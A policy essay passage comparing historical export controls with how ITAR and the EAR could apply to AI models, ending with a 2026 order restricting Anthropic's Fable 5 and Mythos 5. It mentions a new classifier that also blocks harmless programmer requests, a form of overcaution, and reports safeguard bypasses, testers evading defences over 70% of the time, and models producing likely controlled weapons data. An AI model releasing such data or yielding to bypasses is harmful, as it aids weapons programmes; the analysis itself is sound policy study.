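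The government kept some control over encryption exports. As the Sixth Circuit noted, most encryption software in electronic form still needed an export licence under the January 2000 rules unless an exception applied. The old controls may also have delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years, which has some value to an intelligence agency. But officials had wanted to decide whether foreigners could have strong encryption, and they lost that power. This is evidence against even the weak version of the claim, that the state always gets its way eventually.

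### Commercial satellites

The government had much less trouble enforcing its rules on satellites, where the dispute was about what the rules cost. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) traces these rules back to 1976. ITAR generally covered commercial satellites until 1996, when the Clinton administration moved control over them to the Commerce Department.

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, joined a review of the accident. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) quotes the Cox Report, a congressional investigation, which said the Defense Department had concluded that the review probably led China to the true cause of the failure, and that the companies had provided a defence service without a licence. Improvements to rockets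 could also improve ballistic missiles. Congress ordered commercial communications satellites back onto the Munitions List from 15 March 1999.

Hoffner points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket and that the Commerce Department's satellite licences had never covered rocket data. The companies had broken the existing rules, so Congress may not have needed stricter rules for satellites.

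American manufacturers then lost sales, though estimates of the loss differ. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) and Breaking Defense give very different figures for US market share, although both attribute them to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Hoffner takes a third pair of figures from the Air Force study.

| Reported by | US share before the change | US share afterwards |
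|---|---|---|
| Satellite Today | 83% | 50% |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% by 2008 |
| Hoffner, from the Air Force study | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |

Dollar estimates also vary. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, put the manufacturers' losses at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. The Air Force study surveyed 202 companies and business units across the space industry, which reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of ITAR. Both figures come from an industry that wanted the rules changed. The study also found that the State Department had denied fewer than 1% of licence applications. The companies mostly blamed delay. A technical assistance agreement took more than three months on average, and a foreign customer could buy from a European manufacturer in the meantime. The French company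 Alcatel doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the State Department attributed the decline to stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation. Hoffner also cites the collapse of the telecommunications boom and the 2001 recession. He adds that the industry counts revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Many of the satellites in the 1996–98 figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still covered them, so those figures don't reliably show how the industry did without ITAR.

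Hoffner's best evidence is that the US share reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. This makes it hard to argue that ITAR did lasting damage to the industry, though the share might have recovered sooner without it. The Air Force study also notes that the trade association's revenue figures include government satellites, so Pentagon orders may account for part of the recovery. ITAR probably cost American companies sales, especially in China, but the highest estimates include losses that also had other causes.

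Officials eventually decided they could safely relax the rules. Satellite Today's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reported a preliminary finding by the State and Defense Departments that commercial communications satellites could leave the U.S. Munitions List, on conditions, without threatening national security. Export control of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department in November 2014. Congress kept the ban on sales to China, so the government still controlled the exports that had worried it most, though it owned no satellite manufacturers.

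### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep private inventions secret. If the head of an agency considers that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must keep the application unpublished and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The practice began in wartime. The encyclopaedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* says that the government lifted more than 6,500 secrecy orders after the Second World War but had nearly 2,400 in force again by 1951, when Congress made the power permanent.

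The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, compared with 45 in the 2020 fiscal year. For 2025, the web essay *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024, since updated) gives a total of 6,543, after 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals, which is consistent with the Federation's 2024 count.

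Patent secrecy orders affect very few inventions. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications. There were 356 in 2024, but even that would be only about one in 1,700 applications at the same volume. The Federation of American Scientists has stressed that the power extends to private inventions, but none of the 2024 orders applied to a private inventor (someone who was neither a government employee nor a contractor), compared with 29 in 2021.

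The public cannot tell whether agencies use the power well. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the agencies had not released their current criteria. The act also does not cover methods that companies keep as trade secrets, because there is no patent application to block.

### The commercial internet

The internet began as a state project and became a largely private one. The US military paid for the research behind ARPANET, its forerunner, and the National Science Foundation later funded the main American network, which restricted commercial traffic. In 1995 the foundation retired that network and left private companies to carry the traffic. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* argues that the decision to free encryption from state control prepared the way for the internet economy of the early 2000s.

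The internet shows that public funding does not always lead to public ownership, even for a technology with a military origin. People use it to attack hospitals and power grids, and governments police and monitor it, but the US government does not own the companies that run it. Its danger is more diffuse than a bomb's, so it is a weaker test of the claim that state ownership of dangerous technologies is inevitable. Gene synthesis, in which companies make DNA to order, is a stronger counterexample. It also developed as a private business, although the same service that supplies vaccine researchers could supply someone trying to rebuild a virus.

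### What made control possible

Four features help to explain why the outcomes differed. Secret patents are not in the table because they cover many technologies.

| Technology | Scarce physical inputs | Who paid for the research | Civilian demand | Ease of copying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Government | None for weapons, some for nuclear power | Hard, even with the design | State-owned weapons, licensed private reactors |
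| Encryption software | None | Government, then universities and companies | Very high | Trivial | Most export controls loosened |
| Commercial satellites | Specialised parts and rockets | Governments and companies | High | Hard | Private ownership, licensed exports |
| Commercial internet | Few | Government, then companies | Very high | Easy, because the standards are public | Mostly private, with regulation |
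| Frontier AI | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Mostly companies | Very high | Easy with the weights, hard without them | Undecided |

Scarce inputs and difficulty of copying seem to matter most for whether a government can control a technology, while funding and civilian demand matter more for whether the government takes ownership. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but the cases are all American and too few to separate the effects of these four features.

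Politics also led to stricter rules than the technologies' physical features alone would have predicted. Congress tightened the atomic bill after news of Soviet spying and moved satellites back to ITAR after American engineers helped China, in both cases out of fear that a rival had obtained the technology. A similar scandal over stolen model weights could have the same effect.

The answer depends just as much on which technologies are counted. State ownership looks close to inevitable if only weapons of mass destruction count, but it is the exception among everything that officials have listed as a munition. People who think states inevitably take ownership of sufficiently dangerous technologies can reply that encryption and satellites were never dangerous enough to test that claim. They may be right, but they need a measure of danger that does not depend on whether the state took ownership.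 Otherwise every technology that stayed private will count as too harmless to matter. One possible measure is how dangerous officials believed a technology was at the time. Encryption was dangerous by that measure, since a senior State Department official warned in the Bernstein case that it could hide the communications of terrorists and foreign militaries.

### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear technology in its need for scarce equipment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that relies on tracking AI chips. They consider this practical because the chips are expensive, specialised and made by a concentrated supply chain, and because frontier development needs thousands of them. Like the State Department's plan of 1946, the proposal would control physical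 materials. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms keep letting developers do more with the same computing power. A limit on chips would therefore have to tighten over time to have the same effect, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs cannot fall in the same way.

Unlike the atomic bomb, frontier AI has been funded mostly by private investors. The US government therefore could not justify owning it with Miller's argument that taxpayers had developed the whole field.

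AI is similar to encryption in that civilians also want it. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes how armed forces adapt commercial models built for the general public. This makes it difficult to restrict the military technology without restricting the civilian product. The June 2026 order had this problem, because it was aimed at foreigners but Anthropic's American customers lost access to the models too.

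The comparison is least settled on copying. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them as easily as people copied PGP, though running them requires the necessary chips. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that keeping weights secret is futile anyway, because attackers can extract training data and imitate a model through distillation. This overstates the problem, since a developer can cut off suspicious users and an imitation may not match the original. As long as the weights stay on the developer's computers, a government can restrict access by giving orders to one company. The government never had that option with PGP and would lose it for any frontier model whose weights leaked.

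## Does ITAR cover AI models and what they produce?

ITAR once covered encryption programs, and it can cover an AI model in the same way. Coverage depends on the model's connection to an item on the U.S. Munitions List, not on whether it is AI. A model built into a missile has a strong connection, while an ordinary chatbot usually has none. The chatbot's answers may still contain information that ITAR controls.

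It is unclear whether an AI model counts as software or as information under ITAR. ITAR's definition of software includes algorithms and application programs, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Information other than software counts as technical data if it is "required" for designing, making or operating a defence article. A file of model weights resembles both, because a computer uses it to carry out tasks and it stores what the model learned. Both ITAR and the EAR use the word "models", but this doesn't settle the question. ITAR lists it next to "mockups", which suggests physical models, and Mayer Brown points out that the EAR's wording dates back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models.

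### Models built or adapted for a listed weapon

Suppose a company trains a model to recognise warships in images from the camera of a particular anti-ship missile. ITAR very probably covers that model. The company developed the model for use with a defence article, so it meets the "specially designed" test, and its training gave it the properties that let the missile find its target. The company would need a licence to send the weights to a foreign partner or to let a foreign engineer study them in the company's office.

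Adapting an existing model can have the same result, because development under ITAR includes modifying an existing design. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model for the missile, training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of data, has therefore developed something new. The status of the original commercial model does not change.

Software developed for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products, can fall outside the definition of "specially designed" if the developer has documents to prove that purpose. Software counts as general-purpose only if the developer did not know that it was for a particular product or type of product, and knowledge includes awareness that a use is highly probable. The developer of a frontier model surely expects armed forces to use it for something, but that is different from knowing that it will be used in a particular type of product,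 such as a torpedo. A company that wants to keep its main model outside ITAR has good reason to do weapons work on a separate version, with separate records.

Helping to adapt a model can also require permission. An American who helps a foreign defence ministry adapt a model for a listed weapon is probably providing a defence service, even if the ministry downloaded the model for free. It makes no difference whether the weapon is American or foreign.

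### Training data from controlled designs

Drawings, test results and repair manuals for a listed weapon remain technical data when someone puts them into a training set. In *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, the law firm Friling Law tells startups working with the Pentagon that hardware is no longer the difficult part, and that they now have to ask whether their algorithms, training data, weights and shared engineering work count as technical data or defence services.

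Data that does not come from a controlled design is harder to classify. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2026 that training data does not enable anything by itself, but that developers select, label and structure it in ways that increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. A collection of ship photographs could serve almost any purpose, but labelling each one with the class of warship and the angle of approach makes the purpose much clearer. Brockmann adds that many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes classification easier.

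A trained model may also contain some of the controlled data, since it can repeat parts of what it learned even though it does not store them as files. Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*, a Canadian legal guide, warns that users may receive controlled information that a model repeats or combines. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property*, by a British barristers' chambers, argues that a model is controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for a controlled item. The same approach would suit ITAR, whose definition of technical data depends on what the information is for. But it would be hard to prove what a model conveys, because no company can list everything a model can recall. A company that trained a model on controlled drawings would therefore be unwise to assume that the weights reveal none of them.

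A company can reduce the problem by keeping the drawings in a separate database, which the model searches when it answers a question. Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs* warns that this method can also break the transfer rules. The database is still easier to manage, because the company can lock it or delete a file from it but has no reliable way to remove one drawing from a trained model.

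### General-purpose models

Most general algorithms fall outside export controls because the controls cover only technology "required" for a particular listed item. Brockmann explains that under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen countries coordinate their control lists, technology meets this test only if the item needs it to reach the performance, characteristics or functions described in the list. A basic machine-learning algorithm may help to train a missile's recognition model, but it would help just as much with a machine that sorts tomatoes. Brockmann concludes that in most cases the algorithm would fail the test even if the finished model were controlled. The test for software, "specially designed or modified", also requires a link to a particular item. Developers have usually published such algorithms, and information in the public domain is generally exempt.

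A frontier model can do far more than a bare algorithm, but it fails these tests for much the same reason. It helps with thousands of tasks, and no listed weapon depends on it in particular. ITAR therefore probably does not cover general-purpose models today. The EAR have a similar gap. Mayer Brown notes that the underlying statute refers to information "necessary" for an item and the EAR to information "required" for it, but that the Commerce Department never identified the item in its June 2026 order.

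The State Department could close the gap by using its power to control unlisted items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage. It looks for candidates through commodity jurisdiction requests, advisory opinions, public feedback and the monitoring of new technology. A model that was exceptionally good at breaking into military networks might qualify. But ITAR makes little allowance for civilian use, and a listing could require a licence for every foreign employee who works with the weights. The department would be imposing these restrictions on a product with millions of civilian users, which may be why the government has turned to the EAR instead.

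Many countries also have catch-all controls on unlisted items. According to Brockmann, these can apply to software or technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. A general-purpose model could fall under such a rule because of its buyer. Enforcement is difficult because a model crosses the border as data and customs officers do not see it. Officials need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

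### The Law Reform Institute test

A general-purpose model can be outside ITAR and still produce technical data. ITAR's definition of technical data does not depend on who or what wrote the information, so a missile drawing meets it whether an engineer or a chatbot produced the drawing.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of whether this happens in practice. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy organisation, worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed commodity jurisdiction questions for the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. They tested publicly available frontier models from four leading US developers across several categories of defence article on the Munitions List, using only straightforward questions and making no attempt to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced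 information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

The institute describes the test as a proof of concept. It did not try to measure how much controlled information the models could produce, and nobody built anything from the answers to check their accuracy. The institute has kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade ITAR. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test or judging how sensitive the information was. A model that produced controlled information in one category may have produced none in the others.

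These limits bear more on how dangerous the output is than on whether ITAR covers it. A drawing with a serious error is of little use to a foreign missile programme, but it is unclear whether it is still "required" for making a missile, and therefore still technical data. A determined user could probably obtain more than the test's plain questions did. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70% of the time. Developers have released more capable models and changed their safeguards since the test, so current models might do better or worse.

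### Who exports an answer?

If a user in China asks an American model a question and receives technical data, an export has taken place. Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least where one company does both. The user cannot be the exporter, because the user receives the data.

The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. ITAR doesn't define the term, but it assumes the exporter controls the transfer and must get permission for it. An AI company decides who may open an account and which safeguards to install, so it fits both descriptions better than anyone else. Because civil liability is strict, the company could be liable even if a user got around the safeguards.

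The developer is the most likely exporter, though it would be useful for the State Department to confirm this. The argument against this view is that a foreign engineer who designs a missile fin with American drawing software has made the design himself, and few people would say that the software company exported it. The Commerce Department took a related position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown summarises as holding that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The comparison with drawing software fails when a model supplies information the engineer did not have, because technology is then transferred. The opinions also come from Commerce and do not settle how the State Department would read ITAR.

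AI companies face the same risk with their own staff. Employees often use a model before its safeguards are complete, and an answer containing technical data is a deemed export if the employee is a foreign person. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that defence companies already use, with logs of what employees ask the internal models. Monitoring staff is much more practical than checking the public, because an employer knows who its employees are.

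### Is a newly composed answer in the public domain?

A developer's best defence is that its model learned from public material, and ITAR does not control information in the public domain. This defence works when the model repeats a textbook, but less well when it combines scattered facts, or reasons beyond them, to produce a design nobody has published. The hydrogen bomb article of 1979 raised a similar problem under nuclear law, because its author had worked from unclassified sources.

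ITAR also limits how information can enter the public domain. It lists routes such as bookshops and libraries but does not mention the internet. According to Export Law Blog, the State Department once took the position that pictures on the internet were therefore not in the public domain. Universities' advice to their researchers varies. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites without access controls, whereas Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns that whether online information qualifies depends on how it became public, and that proprietary restrictions may disqualify it.

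The EAR's exclusion for "published" information is broader than ITAR's for "public domain" information, and includes anything on a public website that readers may pass on freely. Much of a model's training data would clearly meet the EAR standard but only arguably meet ITAR's. The State Department once proposed to narrow the ITAR exclusion further, so that information released without official approval would not count as public domain, which Export Law Blog called a catch-22. The current definition contains no such general condition.

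Just Security argues that a chatbot's answer is not a publication in its own right either, because it goes to one person rather than to the public. A developer could reply that anyone may ask the same question, but a newly composed design, unlike a library book, does not exist until someone asks for it. The argument is weaker where the model has only rearranged published facts. If that were enough to create technical data, an engineering tutor who did the same for foreign students would need an arms export licence.

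### Why a model cannot classify its own answers

A developer that accepted responsibility would have to know which answers ITAR covers before its model sent them. Human experts can spend hours on one such decision, comparing technical details with the regulations and checking whether the information has been published.

They also need to know who will receive it. In Just Security's example, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the law may forbid a transfer to a Russian in Russia altogether. A chatbot's only information about its users is what they tell it, and they can hide their location and lie about their nationality.

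Software may be able to do part of this work. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports promising early results from using language models to classify items under the Commerce Department's rules. It recommends further tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. Better models are most likely to solve the classification part of the problem. They cannot establish a user's identity in the same way, because the user's question does not contain the necessary facts. A developer would have to check passports or similar documents, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026 when it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans.

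### The case against strict enforcement

The simplest way to comply would be for a model to refuse every question related to a controlled technology. Export controls cover parts of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other civilian fields, so most of the people it refused would be students, researchers and engineers with ordinary jobs. A student who asked how radar filters out noise might be refused, even though library books explain it.

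Strict enforcement might also achieve little. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not work under comparable rules. If their models give the same answers, an American developer whose model refuses loses a customer without keeping anything from an adversary. The EAR allow the Commerce Department to relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but officials make that judgement item by item, and one model can produce information about many items. This objection depends on foreign models being as capable as American ones and as likely to answer. The Law Reform Institute tested only American models, so its results do not show whether they are.

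Export controls can increase the danger they are meant to reduce, as *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues of the rules against the spread of biological weapons. The deemed export rule could have this effect with weapons data. A developer that wants to stop its model from revealing such data has to examine what the model reveals, and it may need a licence before its foreign safety researchers can help.

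Just Security proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for dual-use items. It would not require perfect compliance, which no developer can achieve while users keep finding ways around safeguards. This is more realistic than full enforcement or a blanket exemption, but the government would have to adopt it. Neither department had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs when Just Security made the proposal, and the State Department does not appear to have issued any by early December 2026. Until it does, AI companies have to guess which of their models' answers could lead to a fine. The uncertainty also gives the government some power over them, since it could open a case against one developer for something they all do.

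### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer limit the model's use by refusing questions or closing accounts. The exclusions for public information also make it hard for the government to object to publication. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on model weights but applied only to closed models, as another essay in Just Security explains. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally rescinded it in November 2026.

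Weights that anyone may download and pass on probably count as "published" under the EAR. The answer is less certain under ITAR, which lists specific ways for information to enter the public domain. This uncertainty hardly matters for a general-purpose model that ITAR does not cover, but it matters a great deal for a model trained on controlled designs. Posting such a model online would probably itself be an unauthorised export, and the company could not safely argue that its own breach had made the information public.

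*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate. The Commerce Department's November rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This makes it harder for those companies to train new models, but does not affect copies of models already published.

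According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as well as adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List, which would restrict what the company can buy from American suppliers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

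A Tech Policy Press article argues that safety reviews will have no force unless the government can restrict open models that fail them. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate users. Peng is probably right about models that are already public, so an effective restriction has to come before publication. ITAR can impose such a restriction only on a model it covers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, so a wider licensing system would also face constitutional objections.

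### One model in three forms

If an American company trains a general-purpose model and offers it as a public chatbot, ITAR probably does not cover the model. A user in Brazil could ask how a radar tells aircraft from rain and get a textbook explanation, which needs no licence. But if the user then asks for a detailed design that would reach the performance of a radar on the Munitions List, and the model produces an accurate one that nobody has published, that design is probably technical data. The company has then probably exported it to Brazil without permission, and may never find out.

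A radar manufacturer now fine-tunes a copy of the model on its own controlled drawings and test results to help its engineers. ITAR very probably covers this copy, because the manufacturer adapted it for a defence article and it may reproduce the drawings. The manufacturer has to keep the copy on a restricted network and give access only to US persons or people named in a licence. If the copy develops a fault, the AI company cannot assign a foreign engineer to repair it without a licence. The public chatbot's status under ITAR stays the same.

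The AI company later publishes the weights of the original model. ITAR does not prevent this, because the original was never tied to a listed weapon. A foreign arms manufacturer downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on data from its own radars. It needs no American licence, because no American has given it any technical data or help. If it hired an American consultant to help with the fine-tuning, the consultant would need the State Department's approval.

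By contrast, if an employee of the American radar manufacturer posted the fine-tuned copy online, the State Department could fine the manufacturer. Prosecutors could also charge the employee if the act was wilful, but neither they nor the State Department could recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

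## What happened when the United States put export controls on commercial AI models?

ITAR probably does not cover general-purpose models, so the US government used the EAR to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department withdrew its order after 18 days, before any court ruled on it. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is still unclear whether the law allowed them to.

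### From chips to models

Until 2026, American export controls on AI were almost entirely about chips. From October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could generally still rent the same chips over the internet if they were in the United States or in another country that needed no licence to receive them. Critics called this the "cloud loophole".

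The exception was the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled closed model weights and limited chip exports country by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had still not removed it from the regulations in June 2026. The control on closed weights was therefore formally in place, though unenforced. It would have done little to restrict foreign users of Anthropic's models, because they had only remote access.

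The Commerce Department instead sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that BIS is using such letters more often, and cites one sent to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. Unlike a published rule, a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally capable product can keep selling.

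### The launch and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. About 50 partners had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours in total to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

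The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

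The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and export controls were a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration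 had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It later tested less capable models and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that resist every bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous release, but wanted Congress to define that power, with a fair procedure and technical evidence.

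Anthropic's evidence is more detailed, but it comes from the company's own tests, which covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A more skilled attacker might have got more from the same technique. But Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view, it is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban.

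Officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities through distillation. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report of this fear, but the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. That suggests officials were worried about the technology as well as the company, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

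### How the order ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of intense talks. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to named American organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The organisations operated or defended critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a model or its abilities would reach the wrong people.

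The second letter did not cover Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This order made some sense because the government could check the short list of organisations with access to that version, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before. When the classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, an older model answers instead.

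Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release
- to investigate serious bypasses quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
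- to work with the government and competitors on a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of work it had done with the government for nearly two years. None of the four commitments gives officials a formal veto over a release, but Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The order had restricted only who could use the models, but the government used the talks to gain influence over when Anthropic releases them.

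Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the talks so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it might be able to obey a similar order in future without shutting out Americans.

Customers abroad had learned that they could lose an American model overnight. The Congressional Research Service says the shutdown reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns that overly strict controls lead buyers to switch to foreign products, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop their own. He cites satellites and encryption as earlier examples. He also thinks loose controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, and he sees neither approach as clearly better. Eighteen days is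 too short to show whether Anthropic lost many customers to foreign competitors.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

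Section 744.22 allows BIS to act at once by letter, but it concerns particular countries. Section 4817 is not limited to those countries, but it requires public notice and consultation with other agencies, and members of Congress later questioned whether the department had met those requirements. A court would have to decide whether the department could combine the two provisions to act at once without being limited to particular countries.

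Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5. To require a licence before one of those employees could ask Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the department needed to show that the model was an item under the EAR, that using it over the internet counted as an export, and that a concern about military intelligence in China or Russia justified a restriction on a Canadian. Mayer Brown considers all three steps new.

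### Is a model a controlled item?

The Commerce Department's case is strongest for the weights. The EAR cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, and Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. The Diffusion Rule had already treated them as something the department could control. If the department had restricted only the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it could plausibly have argued that a foreign engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to handle them. But that requirement could have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

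Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, but he did not name the controlled item they were "required" for. The department could have named offensive cyber tools, because the EAR already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. It would then have had to explain why a model used mostly for other work counts as technology for making those tools.

The Harvard Law Review suggests a defence for Anthropic, since the EAR do not control widely disseminated software. The department's theory that every user who asks Fable 5 a question has received the model would strengthen this defence, because it implies that Anthropic had already given the model to a very large number of people. Without that theory, the defence looks weak, because Anthropic had distributed only answers and no copies of Fable 5.

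### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The Commerce Department's own advisory opinions on cloud services make this the weakest part of the government's case. Latham & Watkins describes what each opinion covered.

| Year | Situation | The department's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A customer uses a provider's computers to create technology and then exports it | The provider is not the exporter |
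| 2011 | A cloud provider's foreign IT staff can see customers' controlled data | The provider does not need deemed export licences for them |
| 2014 | Customers use software online without downloading it | The provider has not exported the software |

The 2014 opinion addresses the case most similar to Fable 5, which people also use without downloading. The deemed export rule supports the same conclusion. It applies only to the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

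The department could reply that advisory opinions apply to particular facts and that it never meant these three to settle every question about cloud computing. The 2009 opinion concerned a company that supplied only computing power, whereas Anthropic also supplies the model that produces the answer. The department could also argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

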